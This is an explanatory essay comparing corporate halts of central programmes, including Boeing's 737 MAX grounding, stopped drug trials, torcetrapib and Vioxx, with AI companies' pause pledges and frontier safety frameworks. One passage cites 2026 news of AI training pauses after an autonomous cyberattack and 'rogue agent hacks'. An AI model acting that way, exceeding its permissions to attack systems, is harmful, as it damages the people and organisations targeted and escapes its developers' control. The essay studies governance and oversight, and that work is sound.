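# When companies cancel central technology programmes, and what that implies for AI pause pledges

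## What counts as cancelling a central programme, and what is a pause pledge?

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have publicly promised to stop training or releasing them under stated conditions, usually if tests show a dangerous ability that the company cannot yet guard against. Such a promise is a pause pledge. Keeping it could mean interrupting the work on which most of the company's plans depend, and AI companies have less experience of doing that than some other industries. Drug makers have stopped trials of their most promising drugs, aviation regulators have grounded a manufacturer's best-selling airliner, and companies have given up self-driving car projects after years of heavy spending. Those cases can help show what makes a company stop and what lets it start again. But companies and journalists use "paused", "stopped" and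 "cancelled" loosely, so comparing these cases with pause pledges requires fixed terms.

### Halts, suspensions and cancellations

A halt is any stop to development, testing, production or sale, whether for a week or permanently. It is a suspension if the people involved expect it to end, and a cancellation if the company gives the programme up. The *Glossary Definition* page of ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's register of clinical trials, makes a similar distinction between a "suspended" study, which has stopped early but may start again, and a "terminated" one, which will not.

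Expectations about whether work will resume can be wrong. *General characteristics and reasons for the discontinuation of drug clinical trials*, a study of 312 drug trials that stopped early in mainland China, found that 90 of them later restarted. Problems with the protocol (the trial's written plan) accounted for 31% of the stoppages that ended in a restart, compared with 13% of all 312. This makes sense because investigators can rewrite a faulty plan, but they can't do much about a drug that doesn't work. The reason for a company's halt is therefore probably a better guide to whether work will resume than whether the press release calls it a pause or a cancellation.

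Withdrawal from sale is narrower than cancellation. The company takes back or stops selling a product that customers could already get, but may well continue developing the next version. (The ClinicalTrials.gov status "withdrawn" is unrelated and means that a study stopped before enrolling anyone.) A delay of release is narrower still, since the company holds back a product while development continues, possibly at full speed.

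Every halt has a trigger (the event, measurement or order that sets it off) and a stopping authority (the person or body whose decision stops the work). A suspension should also have a restart condition, something that somebody must show before work resumes. American drug regulation puts all of this in writing. The US Code of Federal Regulations, *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010), defines a "clinical hold" as an order from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to a trial's sponsor to delay a proposed study or suspend an ongoing one. Comments the agency makes without such an order are only advice. FDA procedures give division directors the power to impose and lift holds, and they may not delegate it. The sponsor must answer every deficiency in the hold letter, the agency then has 30 days to reply, and the trial resumes only once the agency has told the sponsor that it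 may. A restart date is a much weaker condition, because it arrives whether or not anyone has fixed the problem.

### When is a programme central?

Companies routinely drop minor projects, but those decisions are weak evidence of whether an AI company would stop its main one. The relevant cases involve strategically central programmes, which can be identified by three tests: whether the programme accounts for a large share of revenue or investment, whether it is a leading part of the company's stated strategy, and whether the company lacks a ready substitute.

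The 737 MAX, the newest version of Boeing's single-aisle 737, passes all three. Boeing (2019) counted 806 airliner deliveries in 2018, of which 580, or 72%, were 737s. The company's annual results (Boeing 2019) show that 256 of those were MAXs, and that the airliner division had fourth-quarter revenue of $17.3 billion, about 61% of the company's total. The MAX made up only about a third of all deliveries, but orders show that Boeing was moving towards it. By January 2018, Boeing (2018) had taken more than 4,300 orders for the MAX since its launch, and its entire backlog was a little over 5,800 aircraft. Boeing's only substitute of that size was the previous generation of 737, which it was still building but was replacing with the MAX.

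The grounding of the MAX partly confirms how much Boeing depended on it. Regulators grounded the aircraft in March 2019, after two crashes that killed 346 people. The following month Boeing (2019) told investors that its forecast for the year did not reflect the effects of the MAX and that it would issue a new one later. Boeing relied on the programme so heavily that it could not forecast its year without it. For the last quarter of 2019 Boeing (2020) reported revenue of $17.9 billion, down 37% on a year earlier, and over the full year its operations used $2.4 billion more cash than they brought in. The suspension was this expensive even though most customers were waiting rather than cancelling, and the backlog still held over 5,400 aircraft.

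Boeing's long-haul 787 is best treated as a borderline case. It made up 145 of the company's 806 deliveries in 2018, or 18%. That share understates its importance to Boeing, because a 787 sells for far more than a 737, and Boeing singled out improving 787 margins in its results for the year. But Boeing also delivered 48 of its larger 777s that year and was developing a successor to the 777, so at least some long-haul customers had an alternative within its range. Stopping the 787 would have hurt Boeing badly without taking away most of its business, so a halt there would be weaker evidence about what companies do when everything is at stake.

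AI companies differ from one another in the same way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells little besides access to its models and products built on them, so developing the next model is central by any definition. Amazon also builds frontier models (the most capable ones of their time), but it earns money from its shops and cloud-computing business too, so keeping the same pledge would cost the two companies very different amounts.

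### What it means for a halt to have worked

A halt counts as successful if it came before further serious harm and work either never resumed or resumed only after someone had fixed the cause.

"Further" is best counted from the first warning that a person or body with the authority to order a halt could have acted on. By that standard, the MAX grounding failed the first half of the test, however well the repair went afterwards, because the first crash was in October 2018 and the halt came only after the second. Counting from the second crash instead would make almost any halt look like a success.

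The test has two weaknesses. Outsiders will find it hard to tell a halt that prevented an accident from one that was unnecessary, because no accident happens in either case. The test also leaves out what is lost by stopping, so a company that abandoned a safe product would pass it. Because the test assesses whether stopping dealt with a danger, it isn't useful for halts where there was no danger, such as when a company drops a project because it has run out of money.

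### Where in the making of an AI model a pause can fall

An airliner programme can be stopped at the design, production, delivery or flight stage. AI development also has distinct stages, and a pause at one can leave the others unaffected. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe these stages in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment with an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations.

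The first large expense is pre-training. Developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or other data, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model (its "weights") so that it makes fewer mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but still needs refining for particular uses.

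Post-training refines the model. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for the outputs the developer wants and penalised for the ones it doesn't. The reward may come from human ratings or, in fields like mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Developers typically alternate between rounds of post-training and testing.

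Then people start using the model, often beginning with the company's own staff. Outsiders can see very little of this internal use. Public release comes in two forms. With a closed model, customers send requests to the company's servers, and the company can cut off access at any time. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, so it can't be withdrawn from sale as a bad drug ordinarily would be.

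The stage at which a company pauses determines which risks the pause can reduce. Withholding a public release does not stop a model from misbehaving on the company's own network or being stolen from it. Delaying the next pre-training run leaves every existing model in service. The pauses of 2026 came at different stages. OpenAI paused some of its training in August (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*). Anthropic then temporarily halted some reinforcement learning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In November, Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

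Pacing is a milder idea than pausing. It means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the November delay, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argued for slowing down instead, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. In the terms used above, Anthropic suspended one stage of its programme as part of a policy of pacing the whole, and either description alone would mislead a reader about how much stopped.

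### Frontier safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Most pause pledges are part of a frontier safety framework, a company's published policy for testing its most capable models and acting on the results. These frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. A typical threshold is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon. If a model reaches a threshold, the company promises to take an action specified in advance. Bengio and colleagues call these promises "if-then commitments".

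In a pause pledge, the test result is the trigger and the required safeguard is the restart condition. The pledge resembles a clinical hold, except that the stopping authority is usually the company itself rather than a regulator.

Companies differ in what they say they will do at the threshold. METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, compared the twelve frameworks then in existence in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine had conditions for halting deployment, meaning putting the model to use, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six had both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Amazon, xAI and Naver had conditions only for halting deployment, Magic and NVIDIA had them only for halting development, and Cohere had neither. All twelve frameworks also had provisions for updating the policy,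 so these counts may have changed since December 2025.

A promise not to deploy a model may not rule out developing it or using it internally. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Amazon's framework repeatedly included commitments not to deploy a model above a threshold without adequate safeguards, but no commitment to pause development. It was also unclear whether "deploy" covered use inside the company, since some passages ruled out only public deployment. On the narrow reading, Amazon could keep its commitments while training the model further and giving it to its own engineers.

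### What the known cases cannot show

The best-known corporate halts are famous because either something dramatic forced the company to stop, or it failed to stop and people died. A collection of such cases is good evidence about how halts happen, including who gave the order and what it took to restart, but it is no evidence of how often they happen.

Clinical trials show how misleading famous cases can be, because a public register lets researchers count the reasons trials stop. Anyone who knew about stopped trials only from the news would surely overestimate the share stopped for harm. Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage*, used a language model to sort the stated reasons for 28,561 trials that had stopped early, which made up 7.9% of studies. The most common reason was too few patients enrolling (37%), while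 safety or side effects accounted for 3.4%. Yerunkar, Carlisle and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring scalable assessment methods for terminated trials in ClinicalTrials.gov*, had people sort the reasons by hand for 367 terminated trials at German and Californian university hospitals and found similar shares: 48% for slow enrolment and 4% for evidence of harm.

These numbers depend heavily on what one counts, because a drug company runs many trials of one drug and can stop a trial without giving up the drug. *Drug Development and the Use of Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Cardiomyocytes* cites an analysis of drug candidates that failed between mid-stage trials and the application for approval in 2013–2015. Among the 174 failures with a stated reason, safety accounted for 24% and company strategy for 15%. Safety looks about seven times as important when the unit is the candidate drug rather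 than the trial, though this ratio is rough because the samples differ in other ways too. A candidate drug is closer than a trial to a programme in the sense that matters for AI, but none of these studies identifies which drugs were central to their makers.

Stated reasons for stopping also deserve some suspicion. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that trials reported as stopping for lack of patients also had weaker genetic evidence behind the drug, which would be odd if enrolment were the only problem. They suspect that some of the sponsors had lost confidence in the drug, whatever reason they filed. Stopped trials are also less well documented. In the German group, Yerunkar and colleagues found results for 35% of terminated trials and 78% of completed ones.

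Airliner designs, self-driving projects and AI training runs have no comparable register, and if a company quietly drops a model before anyone outside has heard of it, no one will add it to a list. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas made a similar point about technologies that governments gave up, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). By his count, states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, but people remember the bombs that exist. Maas adds that people who do learn of an abandoned technology tend to assume it would never have worked, so they don't count abandoning it as restraint.

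Maas concludes that restraint is more common than it looks. For companies, the record could also overstate restraint, because it lacks the programmes that continued past a serious warning and got lucky, leaving no accident to investigate. With an unknown number of cases missing on each side, comparing the number of famous halts with the number of famous disasters would produce a meaningless ratio.

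## Why do companies keep going when the evidence says stop?

Experiments avoid the problem of missing cases, because the researcher gives everyone the same bad news and counts how many carry on. Management researchers have used them since the 1970s to study escalation of commitment, people's tendency to invest more in a failing course of action because they have already invested in it. The effect is less firmly established than its fame suggests. Escalation also can't be the whole explanation, because a company that reads the evidence correctly may still have good selfish reasons to continue.

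### Staw's experiment and its replications

The best-known experiment is in *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976). Business students played an executive at a company with falling earnings, who had to give $10 million of extra research money to one of two divisions. They then saw five more years of results and divided another $20 million between the divisions however they liked. Half learned that the division they had picked was recovering while the other declined, and half learned the opposite. In a second version, somebody else had made the first choice.

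Among students who had made the first choice themselves, those with a failing division gave it 64.8% of the new money, or about $13 million, while those with a recovering division gave it only 46.0%. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports these figures and adds that the effect was weaker among students who had inherited the decision. Staw argued that people who feel responsible for a bad decision try to justify it by making it succeed.

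The experiment showed that bad news changed the students' decisions, but not that those decisions were mistakes. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, the sensible way to divide the money is by expected return on the new investment, and the students had no information about that. Another $10 million might have done the most good in a struggling division.

The effect has also been hard to reproduce. Armstrong and colleagues got the original case materials from Staw and changed the research budget to an advertising or product-design budget. Across seven comparisons with 365 students, the share reinvested after bad results averaged 54.1%, essentially the same as the average after good results, which works out at about 55%. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) stayed closer to the original, translating Staw's text into Polish and keeping the research budget. Their participants, also 365 in number,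 gave more money to the division that was doing well, and whether they had chosen it made no detectable difference.

Other results are more favourable to Staw. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used the standard methods of experimental economics and found that subjects reacted differently to bad news when they had made the first investment and when the news came with a financial loss. The preregistered study *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for the original result. Preregistering a study means publishing the plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

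The broadest summary is *Cleaning up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon, McNamara and Miles, 2012), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies). It linked escalation to personal responsibility, money already spent, and situations where a manager's interests differ from the company's. This gives some support to the responsibility effect, but a meta-analysis reflects any bias in which studies get published, and failed replications have often gone unpublished. Responsibility probably has some effect, though a smaller or less dependable one than Staw found.

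Even where the effect appears, guilt or pride may not be the cause. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey argue in *Preference-based escalation* that most people who chose an option already liked it, whereas a group that inherits the choice includes people who would have picked the other one. The first group would then persist longer even if nobody in it felt a need to justify their choice.

### Managers who kept a failing product

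A better test needs a case where stopping is clearly right. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) gave senior executives such a case, asking them to decide whether to drop a new product after a bad start. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) later reported that between 45% and 100% of them kept the product, depending on the condition. When the researchers showed the same financial information to 20 academic experts, all 20 chose to stop.

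In the control group, 27 of 41 managers acted on the evidence and dropped the product. About a third still kept it, so the conditions the experiment was designed to test don't explain all of the error.

In their 2006 study, Biyalogorsky and colleagues used a similar case to examine why people persist. They asked 142 MBA students and mid-level managers whether a valve manufacturer should spend $2.5 million on machinery for a new product. The forecasts were good, and nearly everyone favoured launching. Two years later in the scenario, market share was well below forecast because of a production fault that nobody could correct. An analyst's revised report put the expected value of continuing far below the guaranteed cash from selling the equipment. Of the 130 participants left after excluding 12 who had opposed the launch or been pessimistic about it, 68 kept the product anyway.

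Some participants had made the launch decision themselves, with the promise of a fast track to senior management if it succeeded. Others had only given anonymous opinions to a boss who decided, and had then spent the two years on a different project. The researchers asked everyone what they believed about the product before and after the bad news. In both groups, people who had started out optimistic read the new figures too favourably. Participants also gave less weight to a measure once it had disappointed them.

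Biyalogorsky and colleagues conclude that the main cause of escalation is an optimistic first belief that people fail to revise, and that people can escalate without having made the first decision themselves. Their data support the first claim well, but the second less firmly. With beliefs held constant, people who had made the launch decision still had roughly twice the odds of continuing as those who hadn't. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.12), but a sample of 126 is too small to rule out a fairly large effect of responsibility. The study does show that handing the decision to someone else may not be enough, since a colleague who shared the original enthusiasm can make the same mistake.

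### Which remedies worked?

The 1997 experiments also compared five ways of getting managers to stop. Boulding and colleagues found that better information did little. Asking managers at launch to write their own rule for when to quit did little either, and Biyalogorsky and colleagues report that some of them simply ignored the rule when the time came. Two remedies did noticeably better:

- committing the manager at launch to a predetermined rule, instead of one the manager had written
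- bringing in a new person to make the decision to stop or continue

Bringing in a new decision-maker was slightly more effective than the other remedy. Neither reduced persistence to the level of the control group, where a third of managers still continued.

The difference between the two kinds of rule matters for pause pledges because a company that publishes a pledge is mostly writing its own rule. The comparison is loose, since breaking a public promise has more serious consequences than breaking a private one in a classroom exercise. But it is some reason to consider who writes the rule as well as how clear it is. Drug companies have gone further by setting statistical stopping boundaries before a trial begins.

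Evidence from outside the laboratory is thinner. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested the idea of separating the first decision from the later one inside a working organisation, and found conditional support for it. Biyalogorsky and colleagues report that changing the decision-maker in commercial lending reduced escalation but did not eliminate it. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) got mixed results in a more recent laboratory test of handing over responsibility. Changing the decision-maker is therefore reasonable to try, but it may not work.

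A company can also rely on an insider who is willing to argue for stopping. In *Why Bad Projects Are So Hard to Kill*, Isabelle Royer (2003) studied two French companies, the lens maker Essilor and the building-materials group Lafarge, each of which spent years on an innovation that failed. She found that enthusiasm had spread from the project's first supporters to nearly everyone around it, and that people treated setbacks as problems to solve on the way to certain success. She saw little sign of incompetence or of managers hiding their mistakes. Royer recommends an "exit champion", a manager with enough credibility to challenge the shared belief and enough persistence to collect hard evidence that the project is failing, whereas a devil's advocate only has to ask awkward questions.

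Royer's account fits the belief problem in the 2006 experiment well. But it rests on two projects picked because they failed, so it can't show how often an exit champion ends a project that would have worked. Companies make that error too, and may learn from it. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that having abandoned a promising project affects later escalation differently from having persisted with a bad one. If a pause turns out to have been unnecessary, the company may also respond differently to the next warning.

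### Does it matter if the programme is the company's only one?

A valve maker can drop one valve and still have a business, and the participants in these experiments had no salaries or shares at stake, so the results are weak evidence about strategically central programmes. Drug development offers better evidence, because many small companies have a single serious drug candidate while large ones have dozens, and both put their candidates through the same stages of testing.

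*Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) follows 235 cancer drug candidates that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002, and compares established companies with early-stage ones that had never brought a drug to market. The early-stage companies were more likely to move a drug from phase I, which mainly tests safety and dosage in a small number of people, to phase II, which looks for signs that it works. But their phase II results were worse, and their drugs were less likely to reach phase III or win approval.

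Small companies dropped fewer drugs after phase I and had poor results in phase II. Guedj and Scharfstein attribute this pattern to managers who were reluctant to abandon their only viable candidate. Shareholders could put their money into another company, but the managers might have no company left to run. At a large firm, managers could move to the next drug. Worse drugs would also explain the small companies' poor phase II results, but should have led them to drop more drugs after phase I, not fewer.

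Part of this has a more innocent explanation. A company with nothing else to develop gives up less by pursuing a drug that will probably fail, because its scientists and laboratories have no better use. Shareholders might even want it to take the risk if the money would otherwise go unused. On either explanation, having no alternative makes a company less likely to stop, and the evidence for this is about as direct as one could hope for without a laboratory experiment. But that evidence concerns drugs that were unlikely to work, and a company might behave differently if its only drug were killing people.

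Companies do respond to evidence when it comes from another company's failure. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) studied what drug companies did after a competitor dropped a project. A rival's exit leaves more of the market to the remaining companies, which is a reason to continue, but it may also mean that the shared scientific approach doesn't work. Krieger compared companies exposed to such news with similar unexposed companies, before and after the news arrived. The bad news about the science outweighed the reduced competition. Companies became more than twice as likely to terminate their own project when the failed one was in the same market and used the same technology.

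This is hard to reconcile with any theory that companies are unable to stop. Companies may find a rival's failure easier to believe than their own because nobody inside has a stake in explaining it away, but Krieger's results don't test that. The results also concern bad news that directly threatens profits. A drug company that learns its approach doesn't work has a strong incentive to save the cost of the next trial. If it learned instead that its approach was profitable but dangerous to others, its incentive to stop would be much weaker.

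### When continuing is the rational choice

Some persistence that looks like escalation makes financial sense. Suppose a company has spent $900 million on a product, needs $100 million more to finish it, and now expects it to earn only $300 million. The project will lose $700 million overall, but finishing it is still worth $200 million more than stopping, because the $900 million is gone either way.

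The more troubling case is a programme that might injure people outside the company. Let p be the chance that continuing causes the harm and H the size of the harm in money. Let s be the share of the harm that the company would bear itself, through lawsuits, fines and lost business. Finally, let D be what a delay would cost the company, including ground lost to rivals. If stopping would remove the danger, a company that looks only at its own expected losses stops when

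**p × s × H > D**

In an invented example, continuing a programme carries a 2% chance of causing $500 billion in harm, of which the company would bear 5%, while a delay would cost the company $2 billion. The company's expected loss from continuing is 0.02 × 0.05 × $500 billion, or $0.5 billion. That is less than the cost of the delay, so the company continues. The expected loss to society as a whole is 0.02 × $500 billion, or $10 billion.

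Society's cost of delay differs from D. If customers switch to a rival, the company loses their business but they still get a product, so much of D may not be a loss to society. But people who would have benefited from the company's product lose something while they wait, and most of that loss never appears in the company's accounts. Unless those losses approach $10 billion, the company's choice is bad for everyone else, even though nobody inside the company has made an error.

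Changing one number at a time shows how far the example is from a halt:

| Quantity | Invented value | The company stops if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm (p) | 2% | above 8% |
| Share the company bears (s) | 5% | above 20% |
| Size of harm (H) | $500 billion | above $2 trillion |
| Cost of delay (D) | $2 billion | below $0.5 billion |

Each of these is a fourfold change, which would be hard for any one measure to achieve. Smaller changes to all three can together be enough to make the company stop. If p rises to 3%, s rises to 10%, and D falls to $1 billion, the company weighs $1.5 billion against $1 billion and stops.

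Courts and legislators can raise s by making companies pay for more of the damage they cause. D, the cost of delay, depends heavily on what competitors do. If $1.6 billion of the $2 billion cost is business that would go to rivals, and the rivals stop too, D falls to $0.4 billion and stopping becomes cheaper than continuing.

A larger H gives the company less reason to stop than the table suggests, because a company can't lose more than it has. If this one is worth $60 billion, its expected loss can't exceed 2% of that, or $1.2 billion, so it will continue whether the possible harm is $2 trillion or $200 trillion. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof". The threat of paying damages afterwards therefore works least well for the worst disasters.

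Stopping also may not remove the danger if a company has rivals. If a competitor would soon cause the same accident, the company that stopped escapes its own liability, but society gains little. AI companies have made a version of this argument against pausing while others continue.

Escalation affects the calculation mainly by lowering managers' estimate of p, the chance of harm. Suppose the true chance is 10%, but managers who have believed in the programme for years read the test results and still put it at 2%. The company's expected loss is $2.5 billion, so it should stop for its own sake, but it continues because it thinks the figure is $0.5 billion. A new decision-maker or an exit champion could correct that mistake. Neither would help if the true chance were 2%, because even a newcomer who judged the risk perfectly would continue if they cared only about the company's losses.

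## How do drug companies stop a leading drug?

In many large drug trials, a data monitoring committee of outside experts reviews the results as they come in, and the company agrees not to look at them. Most industries have no such arrangement for stopping a project. It comes close to combining the two remedies that worked best on managers in the escalation experiments, which were bringing in a new decision-maker and setting a rule in advance.

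### What the committee sees and who decides

A large trial usually assigns patients at random to the new drug or a comparison treatment, without telling patients or doctors who is getting which. This "blinding" keeps their expectations from influencing the results. It also prevents the trial's doctors from knowing whether patients on the drug are dying more often, so someone else has to check.

The company running the trial, called the sponsor, appoints and pays the committee. According to Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), American regulations require a committee only for emergency research on patients who can't give consent. For other studies there is only non-binding advice, such as the draft guidance in the FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024).

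DeMets, Pocock and Julian (1999) reviewed how monitoring committees handle early signs of harm and described how these committees normally work. Members should not represent the sponsor or the doctors running the trial, and should own no shares in the sponsor. They can begin a meeting with an open session, where the sponsor's representatives answer questions. Everyone else then leaves, and the members review deaths and side effects separately for each treatment. Generally nobody else, including the regulator, sees those figures while the trial runs.

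The committee then advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial. A change can be narrow. In a trial of the drug ketanserin for poor circulation in the legs, among patients who were also taking certain diuretics, 35 died on ketanserin and 15 on placebo. Other patients showed no such pattern, so the committee ended the trial only for people on those diuretics.

The sponsor has the final say, but the committee has a lot of power in practice. If the sponsor rejected the committee's advice to stop, it would be giving patients a drug that its own chosen experts thought too dangerous, and the FDA could respond with a clinical hold.

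Some sponsors do have access to the data, though. *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, a comparison of trial protocols and consent forms, found that the sponsor could review data during the trial in 19% of its sample and could stop the trial for any reason in 55%. Only 11 of the 312 stopped drug trials in *General characteristics and reasons for the discontinuation of drug clinical trials* ended on a committee's advice, mostly over serious safety concerns.

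### How strong does the evidence have to be?

Early results fluctuate, so the more often a committee checks them, the more likely it is to see something alarming even if the drug is harmless. Statisticians measure how alarming a result is with a z-score, which is the difference between the two groups divided by the difference that chance alone would typically produce. In a trial analysed only once, at the end, the usual threshold is a z-score of 1.96, which a drug with no effect would reach 5% of the time. If the committee applies that threshold at each of five checks, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%.

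A stopping boundary corrects for this. The most widely used kind, which the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published in 1979, demands overwhelming evidence early on and relaxes as data accumulate. For five equally spaced looks, the limit at look k is

**z = 2.04 × √(5/k)**

| Look | Share of data collected | Limit for z | Chance of a gap this large at that look if the drug does nothing |
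|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | about 1 in 200,000 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | about 1 in 800 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | about 1 in 120 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | about 1 in 44 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | about 1 in 24 |

Over all five looks, the total chance of a false alarm stays at 5%. The high early limits also help keep a committee from abandoning a useful drug because of misleading early results. DeMets and colleagues describe a trial of atenolol after heart attacks in which deaths on the drug were about two standard deviations too high at an early stage. The committee let the trial continue, and in the end the drug cut deaths by 15%.

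These limits apply in both directions, but many committees accept weaker evidence for stopping because of harm than for stopping because of benefit. Declaring a benefit early means persuading doctors everywhere to change what they prescribe, which takes strong proof. If a new drug looks harmful, patients in the trial gain nothing from waiting to learn precisely how harmful it is. In MERIT-HF, a trial of metoprolol for heart failure, the limit for stopping early for benefit was a z of 3.5. The limit for harm started at 2.6 and fell to 2.3. Doctors had previously avoided drugs of this type in heart failure because they feared making it worse, so the planners had a specific danger in mind. (Metoprolol turned out to work, and crossed the stricter limit halfway through.)

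The argument weakens when a drug is already in wide use. Doctors who believe in a treatment won't give it up over an ambiguous result, so the committee may need to continue the trial until the harm is clear, which leaves patients taking a drug that may be harming them. DeMets and colleagues accept this trade-off. They also treat the stopping boundaries as guidelines, and committees do depart from them. In a trial of beta-carotene for preventing lung cancer in smokers and asbestos workers, the committee recommended stopping before the results had crossed the boundary, after a Finnish trial had just found the same harm.

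### Torcetrapib: a billion dollars and one weekend

In 2006 Pfizer was the world's largest drug maker, with annual sales of about $50 billion. About $13 billion of that came from Lipitor, a pill that lowers "bad" cholesterol and was due to lose patent protection in 2010. Pfizer's best hope of replacing that revenue was torcetrapib, which raises "good" cholesterol (HDL). *End of Drug Trial Is a Big Loss for Pfizer* (Berenson, 2006) put the company's investment in the drug at nearly $1 billion and described the rest of its near-term pipeline as almost empty. On 30 November, chief executive Jeffrey Kindler told investors that torcetrapib could be among the most important developments in heart disease for decades. The drug had earned nothing yet, so it fails the revenue test for a central programme, but it was a leading part of Pfizer's strategy and had no ready substitute.

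The main trial, ILLUMINATE, enrolled 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease. Half took torcetrapib with Lipitor and half took Lipitor alone. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reported that after a year the drug had greatly improved the measures it targeted: in the torcetrapib group, HDL ("good") cholesterol was up 72% and LDL ("bad") cholesterol was down 25%.

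An independent committee reviewed the results every month, and nobody at Pfizer could see them. On the evening of Friday 1 December, the committee called to recommend stopping the trial. Berenson reports that Pfizer's chief scientist, John LaMattina, heard at seven the next morning, and that senior executives were on a conference call by eight. They decided to end it less than three hours later. That afternoon the company began telling hospitals to take patients off the drug, and shortly after nine that evening it announced that it was abandoning torcetrapib.

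At that point 82 patients on torcetrapib had died, against 51 in the other group. If the drug made no difference, each death would be like a coin toss, equally likely to fall in either group. With 133 tosses, the gap between heads and tails is typically about √133, or 11.5. The actual gap was 31:

**z = (82 − 51) / √(82 + 51) = 31 / 11.5 ≈ 2.7**

A gap this large would arise by chance about 7 times in 1,000. The later analysis by Barter and colleagues found nearly the same result, a 58% higher risk of death with a p-value of 0.006. Their summary doesn't include the limit the committee had set, but other trials' limits show how close the decision was. With half the deaths that ILLUMINATE's planners expected, the O'Brien–Fleming limit would be about 2.9, and torcetrapib would have fallen just short of it. It would have crossed MERIT-HF's limit for harm at any stage. Pfizer's committee had also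 checked the data far more than five times, which makes a false alarm more likely. But heart failure and other problems were also more common on the drug, and the committee judged that the results could not recover.

Without the committee, probably no one would have noticed the extra deaths. There was about one for every 240 patients on the drug. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* gives a median follow-up of 550 days, so the deaths built up over roughly a year and a half. Across the 100 or so hospitals and clinics in Berenson's account, there was one extra death for every three sites, too few for any doctor to have seen a pattern, even knowing which patients were taking the drug.

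Pfizer had an earlier warning, because it knew that torcetrapib raised blood pressure, a bad sign in a heart drug. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* describes a separate trial in which systolic pressure rose by 2.8 mm Hg, and in ILLUMINATE it rose by 5.4. But the expected benefit from raising HDL was large, and only a trial the size of ILLUMINATE could show whether it outweighed the harm from higher blood pressure. This halt did well by the standard of stopping before further serious harm.

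The halt was also easy in one important way, because the committee's news destroyed the programme's commercial value as well as revealing the danger. A drug meant to prevent heart deaths had turned out to cause them, so it had no chance of approval and Pfizer had nothing to gain by continuing. The company didn't need the threat of lawsuits to stop. Berenson notes that patients in trials sign waivers and that Pfizer would not face the product liability claims then piling up against its rival Merck. AI companies can't count on a safety finding to remove the commercial reason to continue, since a model that fails a safety test may be just as useful to paying customers as before.

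The cancellation also left open whether the whole approach was dangerous, which Barter and colleagues could not rule out. *Beyond Body Weight*, a much later review, attributes the harm to side effects particular to torcetrapib, including changes in blood pressure and body salts. Merck carried on with a similar drug, anacetrapib, which modestly reduced heart attacks in a trial of about 30,000 people in 2017, but the company then decided not to seek approval for it.

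### Vioxx: four years between the warning and the withdrawal

Merck gave up substantial revenue when it stopped selling its painkiller Vioxx. The drug had been on sale since 1999 and brought in about $2.5 billion in 2003, or 11% of Merck's sales. It was important to Merck, but less central than the 737 was to Boeing.

The warning came in 2000 from VIGOR, a trial of about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Merck wanted to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach than naproxen, an older painkiller, and it was. But 20 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen. The trial's monitoring committee saw during the trial that serious heart problems were about twice as common on Vioxx, but let it finish.

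VIGOR had no placebo group, so the result could mean either that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation because naproxen reduces blood clotting in a somewhat similar way to aspirin. The FDA added the heart findings to the label in April 2002, and Vioxx stayed on sale.

Merck had started APPROVe, a placebo-controlled trial of about 2,600 people, to see whether its drug Vioxx prevented bowel polyps. In September 2004 the trial's monitoring committee advised stopping it because 46 patients on Vioxx had suffered heart attacks, strokes or similar events, against 26 on placebo. Merck ended the trial and withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September, though no regulator had ordered it to.

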